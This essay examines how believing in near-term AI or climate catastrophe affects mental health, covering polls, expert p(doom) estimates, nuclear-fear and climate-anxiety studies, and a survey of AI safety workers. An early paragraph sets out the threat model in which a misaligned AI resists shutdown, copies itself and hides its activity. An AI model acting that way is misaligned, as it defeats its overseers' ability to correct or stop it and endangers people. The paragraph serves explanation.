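# How believing in near-term existential catastrophe affects mental health, families and children

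## What is a doom belief, and how many people hold one?

A doom belief is the view that an existential catastrophe is fairly likely within one's own lifetime or that of one's children. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's future. Earlier generations expected one from nuclear war or divine judgement. Today the most commonly feared cause is artificial intelligence, though some people expect a catastrophe from climate breakdown. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Their timelines are their estimate of how soon AI that surpasses humans will arrive. A doom belief about AI requires both a fairly high p(doom) and fairly short timelines, so somebody who puts the chance at 20% but expects superhuman AI in two hundred years does not hold one.

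"Doomer" is an informal word for a person with a high p(doom), and "doomerism" is the fatalism that other people attribute to doomers. Both words are often insults. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025), a radio report for the American network NPR, describes app developers at a San Francisco event using the term p(doom) half-jokingly. One developer, Jonathan Liu, put his at around 50% and said he was smiling "because there's nothing we can do about it".

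The AI safety community consists of researchers, policy workers, campaigners and forum writers who try to prevent an AI catastrophe. It overlaps only partly with the doomers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spent about ten years trying to make AI go well, decided the effort was going poorly, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But at the nearby University of California, a member of the student AI safety club told Kaste that he mostly feared AI would do students' thinking for them, and another said that doom did not seem the most likely outcome.

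Experts who think AI could kill everyone start from the fact that companies are using AI to help build better AI. If that loop speeds up, systems could become far more capable than people (superintelligent) before anyone understands how they work. Nobody yet has a reliable way to align such a system, which means giving it goals that match human interests. A system with other goals would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't achieve them once switched off, and so a reason to copy itself and hide what it is doing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the means it might then use, including biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and adds that people could also deliberately use powerful AI to do the same. Competition makes it hard for any one company to stop. Critics reject various steps in this argument. Some told Kaste in 2025 that current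 training methods could not reach even human-level intelligence, but progress since then has made that objection harder to sustain.

### September 2026

NPR first reported on these worries in 2011, when they sounded like science fiction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI", but most people still paid little attention. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately".

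The resignation of Coxon, a junior employee, might have gone unnoticed if Evan Hubinger had not replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team and was staying in his job. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

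Millions of people, including parents, first came across the idea that week. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views of Coxon's post, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million on X, though a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing. Senator Ted Cruz, who mostly wants America to beat China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". According to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to slow AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon afterwards called the fears a hoax. Other sceptics pointed out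 that Anthropic was weeks away from going public and suspected marketing.

### What the experts' numbers mean

Hubinger's figure was not unusual. In the estimates Axios collected that week, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the probability at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and Amodei at between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10% to 20%.

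Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, does not give a number. He says any guess would be a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". How likely that makes it depends on how likely one thinks nuclear war is, but he plainly means that the probability is low. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award for the same line of research and disagree completely about where it leads, so anyone who adopts a doom belief because experts hold it has chosen which experts to listen to.

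Nobody calculates these figures in any strict sense, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted model to run. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities, presumably including himself, are "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a "gut feeling". The figures also describe different events. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years. Amodei's 25%, which he gave to Axios in 2025, was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which many people could survive. Other people count the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, and many give no date. Two people who both say 20% may therefore be predicting very different outcomes, which will make it harder for researchers to sort people by p(doom) and compare their mental health.

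The same number can also mean different things to the speaker and the listener. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A researcher who says it may mean "I have no idea, and this is too serious to round down to zero". People outside the industry hear it the way they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff, and a parent may hear a one-in-ten chance that their children will die.

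### What the pollsters asked

Polls on AI and extinction have produced figures from 27% to 73%, and much of that spread probably comes from the wording.

YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025. It asked how likely they thought several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future", including "AI will destroy humanity". Twenty per cent thought this very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% combined, because of rounding).

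That is a soft majority. The 53% probably includes some people with no opinion who had to pick an answer, because the published answers run from "very likely" to "not likely at all", with no "not sure" option. When YouGov did offer that option, on whether AI would be good or bad for humanity as a whole, 13% chose it. Respondents also agreed with predictions that are hard to reconcile. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. Those shares total 124%, so at least about a quarter of the sample must have called both likely. This does not look like a view that people had worked out beforehand.

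Seven months later, between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Only 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, half the share in the YouGov poll (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The difference isn't good evidence that Americans had become less worried, because YouGov polled all adults rather than voters, and "go extinct" may strike people as more final than "destroy".

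After the September warnings, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September. According to SmarterArticles, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used that total in its headline. It combines the 17% who called this outcome almost certain, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Both someone who shares Hinton's 10% estimate and someone who has barely thought about the question could honestly answer "moderate".

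Questions about concern get even higher percentages. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. People can be concerned about that possibility without thinking it likely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

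A "concerned" answer is also hard to interpret. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat. A person who thinks the chance is one in a million could fairly answer "very", because the outcome would be so terrible, or "not at all", because it is so unlikely. Answers have also since become more divided by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so some of the rise among liberals may reflect whom they trust more than what they expect.

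Several other large percentages from the same months measure more general concerns about AI, though they are easily mistaken for fear of extinction. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), an October report on an AP-NORC poll, puts the share who think so at 64%. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a share that has barely changed since 2023.

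Nobody has properly measured how many people hold a doom belief, which is about the next few decades. YouGov asked about any point in the future, and POLITICO's pollster asked about "someday". The 17% who told POLITICO's pollster that destruction was almost certain, and the 27% of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely, are probably better guides than the majorities in the headlines. Even those shares may be higher than they would be if the questions set a deadline.

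### Agreeing with a pollster and living by the belief

In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. They made up about nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

The October 2025 survey has a similar gap. While 53% told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity, only 47% said that its effect on humanity would be mostly negative, and only 32% expected a mostly negative effect on their own life. Some respondents may have been thinking of destruction centuries away. I suspect many answered each question without considering their other answers.

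Inaction is weak evidence that people are insincere about doom, although SmarterArticles treats it as the telling fact. Liu may sincerely believe his 50% estimate, even though he smiled. If he is right that nothing can be done, he has no reason to march, and he still has to pay his rent. About 300 people joined a march through London on 28 February 2026 that its organiser, the campaign group PauseAI, called the largest protest ever on AI safety. The march took place six months before the September warnings, so it is little evidence of how people responded to them.

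Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College whom Kaste interviewed, has acted on the belief. He has a potentially fatal brain condition and has put off the risky surgery that could correct it. He expects superhuman AI to end civilisation within a few years, which would leave him little to gain from the operation. If he is very lucky, he thinks, AI will instead spare him and offer a safer treatment. A poll would record the same answer for Miller and for someone who thought about the question for four seconds, though findings about one may not hold for the other.

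### Belief, worry and illness

Even someone who lives by the belief can be mentally well. Assigning a probability is a judgement, and a person can make it without feeling anything. Worry is repeated, unpleasant thinking about the subject, and most worried people are not ill. Clinicians diagnose an anxiety disorder when fear or worry is excessive, persists and interferes with ordinary life, but it is hard for a therapist to judge whether fear is excessive without knowing how likely the feared event is. Depression involves at least two weeks of low mood or lost interest in nearly everything, usually with other symptoms such as poor sleep, exhaustion or hopelessness. Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness caused by work. A campaigner with a p(doom) of 2% can burn out from working eighty-hour weeks, and a depressed person may arrive at a high p(doom) because everything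 looks hopeless to them.

Whether researchers can tell these sequences apart depends on how they collect their data. A cross-sectional study measures people once, so if it finds more depression among people with a high p(doom), it cannot show whether the depression or the belief came first. A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly and can show the order, although something else may still have caused both.

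## How could expecting catastrophe cause distress, and does the evidence show that it does?

In 2023 a content writer began to worry that a chatbot would take her job. Her employer promised that people would keep leading the work for the time being, which didn't comfort her much. While reading about AI, she came across Geoffrey Hinton's warnings soon after he left Google, and went from fearing for her job to fearing for her life. She spent a month looking for a calmer consensus among experts and couldn't find one. By the time she asked on an internet forum how others coped, she was spending every free moment looking up other people's AI timelines and p(doom), their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Her friends and family thought the whole subject ridiculous.

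Her account includes most of the ways a doom belief might cause distress. But she also described herself as prone to anxiety and had worked herself up over other worst-case scenarios before, so her anxiety may have led her to the belief, rather than the belief making her anxious.

### Uncertainty and lack of control

Unlike a student who dreads an exam, a person who expects catastrophe at some point in the next twenty years doesn't know when the threat will be over, so an uneventful month brings little relief. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, Jo (2026) attributes the fear of an AI catastrophe to this kind of threat, which people find hard to predict, influence or control. People who tolerate uncertainty badly treat not knowing as a danger in itself and assume the worst outcome they can think of.

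Fear usually fades once a person has done something about its cause. In *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) describe a useful form of anxiety, practical anxiety, which makes people look for information and change what they do. They argue that this doesn't work well for climate change, which is complex and has no clear solution, so the anxiety can grow until it overwhelms people. The content writer was in a similar position, because she knew only school maths and a little web coding and did not expect to solve AI alignment with them.

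But lack of control can also be a relief. Jonathan Liu, the app developer who put his p(doom) at about 50%, said he was smiling because he could do nothing about it. If the distress comes from uncertainty, someone with a p(doom) of 50% should feel worse than someone at 99%. That prediction is counterintuitive, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### Rumination

Rumination means going over the same distressing thoughts again and again without reaching a decision. The content writer compared her reading to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors. Every expert gave a different number, so she kept looking for another answer. When experts disagree like this, reassurance from one lasts only until she reads the next. Jo advises clinicians to ask patients whether they search for AI news repeatedly and struggle to stop, and whether they use AI itself for reassurance.

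Existential catastrophe is a subject that lends itself to rumination. Jo, drawing on earlier work by Li and Huang, describes three ways people learn to fear something: being hurt by it, seeing it hurt someone else, or being told about it. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so people acquire the fear from what they read, hear and imagine, and someone who reads about it all day gets a lot of exposure. Reading for hours isn't rumination in itself, though. A researcher may read the same forum posts and stop once she has what she needs.

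### A shortened future

Education, saving and psychotherapy take effort now and bring benefits later. To someone who expects a catastrophe before then, the effort looks pointless, and a person who gives it up also loses the routine and hope that came with it. The content writer found it very hard to motivate herself to save money, look for a job she liked or sort out her mental health. Giving up on treatment is especially worrying, because untreated depression can make everything else look pointless too.

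Research on people who expect to die young offers some support. *Adolescent expectations of early death predict young adult socioeconomic status* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, 2012) reports that American teenagers who did not expect to reach 35 were 73% more likely than other teenagers to end up with only a high school education, even after the researchers adjusted for violence, drug use, parental education and neighbourhood poverty.

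Whether giving up a plan distresses someone must depend on the plan. A person who quits a law degree they hate because they believe the world is ending may feel much better.

### Guilt at not doing enough

Some young people probably feel both helpless and guilty about climate change. The two feelings seem hard to combine, because people feel guilty when they think they could help and haven't. But when Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 51% said that climate change made them feel helpless and 50% said that it made them feel guilty.

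Altruistic people may suffer more from expecting catastrophe. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, Gordon, Bower and colleagues (2026) found that young Australians who scored higher for altruism were more distressed about the climate, even after the researchers allowed for depression, stress and anxiety. The researchers had not expected this, since altruism normally goes with better wellbeing. Their explanation is that wanting to help becomes painful when helping seems to achieve nothing, and 72% of participants did not believe their own actions were making a difference.

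This could be worse among people working to prevent an AI catastrophe. If everyone's life is at stake, no amount of work is obviously enough, and a campaigner who takes a day off can always wonder whether working that day would have made a difference.

### Why many believers feel little

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, many of whom had stopped feeling anything while people died around them. He called this psychic numbing. He later argued that people who live under the threat of nuclear war do something similar but milder, knowing the facts but shutting out the feelings that ought to go with them.

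A less dramatic explanation is that human extinction is abstract, and people may find it easier to fear something they can picture. Neuroscience News reports a University of Zurich study in which people were more concerned about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about a theoretical future in which it threatens humanity. They may have thought extinction unlikely, though, so the study is weak evidence about people who think it likely. Habituation probably matters too. Someone who has discussed extinction for ten years reacts to it less than someone who has just heard about it.

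People who have got used to the idea of catastrophe are probably fine, but those who have numbed their fear may have dulled other feelings too, and the fear could return when something makes the danger vivid. Both groups would look calm, and they might well score the same on an anxiety questionnaire.

Most young people do not feel strong emotion even about climate change, which they hear about constantly. *Emotional Needs in the Face of Climate Change* reports median scores of 11 for climate anxiety and 25 for general anxiety in a nationally representative sample of 1,006 young Dutch adults.

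### Doesn't everyone expect to die?

Everybody is going to die and nobody knows when, but most people are mentally well anyway. People who lose their belief in heaven don't usually break down, and old people, who have the least time left, are not all in despair. Some people who think existential catastrophe is likely conclude that the risk is just another form of mortality and needn't trouble them more than the usual form does.

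This is a good argument against the idea that uncertainty and lack of control are enough to make people ill, because ordinary death involves both. It is weaker against the idea that a shortened future causes distress. A healthy thirty-year-old can plan on another fifty years, but one who expects a catastrophe by 2035 expects to lose most of them. Parents facing ordinary death can also take comfort in expecting their children to outlive them, and scientists in hoping that somebody will use their results, but extinction would rule out both.

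A terminal diagnosis is in some ways a closer comparison, and depression is common among the terminally ill. But they also have to cope with pain, disability and dependence on others, whereas a person who expects AI to kill everyone in ten years may live comfortably until then. I expect the burden to lie somewhere between the two. People can clearly hold a doom belief without distress, but that doesn't settle how often the belief is the cause when believers are distressed.

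### Finnish teenagers who feared nuclear war

The best evidence that fear of a catastrophe comes before mental illness is from Finland. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) surveyed pupils at ten high schools between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991, the day before the Gulf War broke out, and asked how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Of the 1,493 who answered, 47% agreed to take part in a follow-up, and 92% of those eligible replied in 1995.

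The researchers wanted to identify disorders that began after the fear, so they excluded 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier. That left 626 people, 400 of them women. In 1995 the participants filled in the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test that covers strain, low mood, poor sleep and difficulty coping. The researchers counted a score of 5 or more out of 36 as a common mental disorder.

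| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Scored 5 or more in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 (0.88–2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 (1.26–3.21) |

Among pupils who feared nuclear war at least weekly, 59 later had a high score and 82 did not. Among those who never feared it, 63 did and 199 did not. Dividing the first number by the second in each group gives the odds of a disorder, which were 2.27 times as high in the group with frequent fear. This odds ratio fell to 2.01 after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the pupils (their abstract gives 2.05). Before adjustment, the risk was about three-quarters higher with frequent fear (42% against 24%), not double. Pupils who were afraid less than once a week had a slightly higher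 rate of disorders than those who were never afraid, but this may be chance, because the confidence interval for their odds ratio includes 1.

Poikolainen and colleagues tested fourteen other factors as possible explanations, including sex, social class, self-esteem, recent misfortunes, social support and a general tendency to depression. Only two stayed in the final analysis, trait anxiety (a general tendency to feel anxious) and an "immature defence style" (dealing with painful feelings through habits such as denial and acting out). Trait anxiety was a stronger predictor than nuclear fear. The most anxious pupils had 4.48 times the odds of the least anxious.

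One of the characteristics that dropped out was whether pupils saw their own personal future as meaningful and manageable; their answers made no difference to later disorders. If fear of nuclear war caused harm by making the future seem meaningless, we would expect these answers to make some difference. But three questions to a seventeen-year-old are a crude measure, so this is only weak evidence against the shortened-future mechanism.

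The study is better evidence of causation than anything else on nuclear fear, but it is still not very good. The pupils did not take the General Health Questionnaire in 1990, so some may already have been unwell. Excluding those who had used mental health services would not remove pupils who were distressed but had never told anyone. Poikolainen and colleagues point out that the questionnaire detects recent changes. They also argue that unmeasured factors are unlikely to explain the result, because adjusting for many characteristics barely changed it. But that argument depends on which characteristics they included, and they left out mental illness in the pupils' parents, for example. The study could also underestimate the harm, because if fear of war made some pupils more anxious in general, adjusting for general anxiety would hide part of it.

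The bigger problem for understanding doom beliefs is that the researchers asked pupils how often they were afraid of nuclear war, but never how likely they thought it was. A seventeen-year-old who was sure nuclear war was coming but felt calm about it would have answered "not at all". The study is therefore evidence that frequent fear of catastrophe is a bad sign for mental health, but it provides almost no evidence about people who expect catastrophe and aren't afraid. Poikolainen and colleagues leave open whether the fear helps to cause disorders or is an early sign of an existing vulnerability.

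Adults show a similar pattern. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 German adults in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Probable depression was more common in people who were more afraid of war, with an odds ratio of 1.22 for fear of nuclear war and 1.25 for fear of conventional war. These results show no sign that fear of nuclear war does more harm, though many people presumably feared both. Because the study was cross-sectional, depression may have caused the fear.

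### What the climate studies measured

Hickman and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries, including Finland and Nigeria, in May and June 2021. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. When asked whether climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed", 56% said yes, with the share ranging from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India.

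That last answer probably shouldn't count as a doom belief, although most young people in these countries gave it in 2021. Respondents could only answer yes, no or prefer not to say, so a "yes" could mean anything from a passing gloomy thought to a settled conviction. The researchers chose this format to make the survey easy to answer across languages and cultures, and they acknowledge that it could not measure how severe anyone's distress was.

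The correlations were also modest. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, worry about climate change correlated with reported harm to daily life at 0.22, so differences in worry accounted for about 5% of the differences in harm. The number of negative thoughts, including the one about doom, correlated with harm at 0.32, which accounted for about 10%. People who are generally having a hard time might report more worry, more negative thoughts and more harm, which would produce correlations like these even if thinking about climate change did not cause the harm.

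Hickman and colleagues write that such high levels of distress "will negatively affect the mental health" of young people. They also admit that they did not measure mental health and so cannot assess whether climate anxiety affects it. Their findings therefore do not establish the first claim. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis.

Their most useful finding for AI may be that, among equally worried people, those who felt more betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts about the climate. This too is only a correlation, but it suggests that distress depends partly on who seems to be letting the disaster happen. Jacob Coxon's claim that AI executives privately fear what they are building could upset people partly for that reason.

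Very few researchers have followed people over time. Gordon and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies of young people's negative emotions about climate change, most of them cross-sectional. They surveyed 323 Australians with an average age of 20 in 2020 and resurveyed those they could in 2021. Participants rated how often thinking about climate change gave them each of twelve feelings, which produced a distress score from 0 to 36. Each extra point on this score was associated with 0.11 more points on a depression scale from 0 to 42.

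That is small. Moving from no climate distress to the highest possible score would add about 4 points of depression, roughly the width of the scale's "mild" band. The result for stress was similar. More distressed people used slightly fewer drugs, but distress had no clear link with sleep, alcohol or anxiety. The anxiety result seems strange because most people call this distress climate anxiety. Gordon and colleagues explain that the anxiety questions were mostly about panic and fear of particular situations, while the stress questions came closer to chronic worry.

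Even the small effect may partly reflect overlap between the two scales. The climate distress score includes "depressed", "hopeless" and "stressed" among its twelve feelings, so a depressed person is likely to score highly on both. The analysis also pooled the two years, so it did not cleanly test whether distress in 2020 came before depression in 2021. Gordon and colleagues found no evidence of the reverse sequence, in which poor mental health leads to later climate distress, but with so few participants they could easily have missed it. The sample and timing were also unusual. About half the participants were at least moderately depressed at the start, when the country had just been through its worst wildfire season and was in the middle of a pandemic.

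### Teenagers who expected to die young

A belief in near-term catastrophe is partly a belief about how long one will live. In 1994–95 the US National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, which followed teenagers over time, asked more than 20,000 school pupils how likely they were to live to 35. About one in seven put their chances at 50–50 or worse.

*Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors* (Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues, 2012) followed up the same people in 2008, when they were 24 to 32. Those who as teenagers had given themselves a poor chance of reaching 35 were 29% more likely to have seriously considered suicide in the past year than those who had been "almost certain" they would reach it, and about twice as likely to have attempted it. The comparison adjusted for depressive symptoms in adolescence, childhood abuse, and suicide among family and friends.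 Only 1.6% of the whole group had attempted suicide in the past year, so even a doubled risk was low.

The reverse was also true. Pupils who had attempted suicide, been arrested or been injured in a fight were more likely to expect an early death when researchers asked again one and seven years later. *Unrealistic fatalism in U.S. youth ages 14 to 22*, a separate survey, found that recent hopelessness strongly predicted expecting to die young. This expectation and distress probably reinforce each other, at least in this group.

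Applying these numbers to people who fear AI would be a mistake, because a software developer who gets a high p(doom) from reading arguments is in a very different position from the young people in these studies. About 43% of the fatalistic youths in that survey thought they would probably die by suicide, an expectation that reflects their mental state more than a forecast of an outside event. In the larger study, some of the pessimistic teenagers were right. Those who had given themselves poor odds died at about twice the rate of the others in early adulthood. A boy in a violent neighbourhood knows something about his prospects, and the same violence can damage his mental health whatever he believes about the future.

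Most of these teenagers also changed their minds. The share who gave themselves poor odds fell from 14% to 7% at ages 18 to 26, and only about 2% did so both times.

### Has anyone shown this for AI?

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures people's p(doom) and then follows their mental health. The closest is a survey by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. They found that lonelier people, and people higher in neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while people with better social health (a mixture of sociability, social competence and self-esteem) viewed it more favourably. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that the survey took place in June 2023, with 402 Americans recruited online. Most of them disagreed with statements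 such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

This doesn't prove that people who expect catastrophe are neurotic and lonely, because the link was with views of AI's impact generally. A lonely person may dislike chatbots without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. The wording is also a problem, because people high in neuroticism worry about many things and will be quicker to agree with a sentence that begins "I worry that". Someone who calmly puts the chance of extinction at 30% might disagree with it. Even if the link is real, the survey can't show which came first, because it was cross-sectional. Far fewer people had heard the arguments when the participants answered, three years before the warnings of September 2026.

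Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, tried to measure the dread more directly. They recruited 300 people in Saudi Arabia through social media between July and December 2023. They added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each statement in an established questionnaire about death, fate, guilt and meaninglessness. They reported that 96% of participants were anxious about death and 93% about a meaningless life, and warned of a "potential psychological pandemic".

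Alkhalifah and colleagues' own results suggest that their questionnaire measured how participants felt about death and meaning in general, rather than about AI. Nearly half the participants had not heard of recent developments such as ChatGPT, yet they scored 8.62 out of 13 on average, almost the same as the 8.65 for people who had used the chatbot. If AI were causing the dread, those who had never heard of these advances should have scored much lower. Most participants probably skipped over the added phrase about AI. A comparison group that answered without the phrase would have tested this, but the study had none. The paper also lists the same 211 people as single in one table and married in another. The study was a reasonable first attempt at a new question, but the 96% is not evidence about AI.

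More recent work has mostly looked at AI anxiety more broadly. Jo distinguishes five kinds: anxiety about keeping up with the technology, losing one's job, opaque or intrusive systems, machines that seem human, and a catastrophic future. Somebody with a high overall score may therefore never have thought about extinction. The main questionnaire Jo recommends, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, has four parts, none of them about extinction. Jo also cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which stress about AI technology accounted for about 12% of the differences in anxiety, but the stress measure covered the general strain of living with technology. Jo concluded in August 2026 that evidence of a causal link between AI anxiety and psychiatric symptoms remained limited, and the evidence for doom beliefs in particular is even weaker.

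### Is the fear really about something else?

Some critics argue that anxiety leads people to expect catastrophe, rather than the reverse. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an online essay, argues that AI doomers project anxieties about their own lives and society onto a new technology. It compares some doomers to people with paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or schizophrenia, and observes that many people who fear AI also fear climate change and economic collapse. The essay includes no data on doomers' mental health. One reader, who was not a doomer, replied that complex societies such as Rome's have collapsed, and that AI could cause terrible suffering without killing everyone. People can worry about such outcomes without having a mental disorder or projecting other anxieties.

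Other critics attribute the fear to history or incentives. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to earlier nuclear dread. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, proposes that well-informed people predict extinction because they have something to gain from making that prediction.

Projection plausibly explains why some people expect catastrophe. Trait anxiety predicted later disorders in the Finnish pupils more strongly than fear of war did, and hopeless teenagers are more likely to expect an early death. The content writer also fits this explanation fairly well. But projection can't easily explain everything, because the Finnish pupils who were often afraid of nuclear war had more disorders later than less fearful pupils with similar trait anxiety.

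Projection, whether or not it explains the belief, has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The CSIS author assumes that the belief is false ("The question is not whether they are right, since they are not") and then explains why people hold it, so the explanation can't serve as evidence that it is false. Anxious people are sometimes right, as when a person with hypochondria gets cancer. Optimism about AI can be explained in the same way, and that wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company has a motive to think AI is safe, and in Guingrich and Graziano's survey, sociable and self-confident people felt better about AI.

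Temperament matters when people rely on someone else's judgement, as most people must on this subject. If a forecaster has predicted disaster from every new technology for thirty years, the same prediction about AI is weak evidence. The case for worrying about alignment would be no weaker, because it doesn't depend on that forecaster's word. Likewise, the content writer's earlier false alarms may help explain why Hinton's warning frightened her so badly, but they are no reason to think Hinton is wrong.

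## How strained are people who work on AI safety, and is the belief to blame?

If believing in near-term catastrophe harms people, the harm should be easy to find among those who work on AI safety, because they think about catastrophe as part of their job. But many of them also have competitive, temporary jobs, which make people miserable in fields unrelated to catastrophe too, so any strain in this group may not come from the belief.

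### What Greenberg's survey found

The best available figures come from Spencer Greenberg, founder of Clearer Thinking, which makes online self-improvement tools. He described them in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers tackling problems such as AI risk and pandemics. The episode came out the same day as his self-help book.

Clearer Thinking recruited survey respondents through an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Anyone who worked or had worked on a "high-impact" problem could take part anonymously. The invitation listed AI safety alongside climate change, animal welfare and global health. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez (2026), the podcast's host, puts the total at about 80. Most were between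 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. The median respondent chose six items from a list of psychological problems connected with their work.

| Problem | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
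| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

Fifty-two per cent said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back their work or leaving it.

The true rates are probably lower, because Greenberg's respondents were volunteers. The invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, and somebody who is struggling has more reason to click on that than somebody who is fine. Research on academics suggests this effect can be large. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) combined 148 studies and four large databases. On a severity scale from 0 to 100, studies that took whoever volunteered averaged about 36, while those that surveyed everyone or a random sample averaged about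 19. The two sets of studies did not all measure the same problems, so volunteering may not explain the whole gap.

The answer options may have biased the results in the same direction. When Greenberg's team asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, a couple of respondents complained that no option let them say it had helped.

Even a random sample of 80 people would leave each percentage uncertain by about ten points either way, so burnout's narrow lead over guilt could be due to chance. Greenberg also gave no separate figures for AI safety workers, which is a bigger limitation. A campaigner against factory farming can feel guilty and burnt out without thinking that humanity is in danger. Someone who relayed the figures on the EA Forum as evidence about AI safety workers assumed that those workers were much like the other respondents, or worse off, but admitted to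 not having checked.

### Strain more than illness

Greenberg said that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, although 54% reported anxiety. A researcher who lies awake worrying about an experiment but runs it well the next day could truthfully tick two or three boxes on the survey without being ill.

The most common complaints were also about work that never feels finished or good enough. Hopelessness, which is closer to the core of depression, was much less common. The 29% figure probably includes some people who feel hopeless about AI policy but all right about the rest of their lives, because Greenberg's team asked about hopelessness and depression as a single item.

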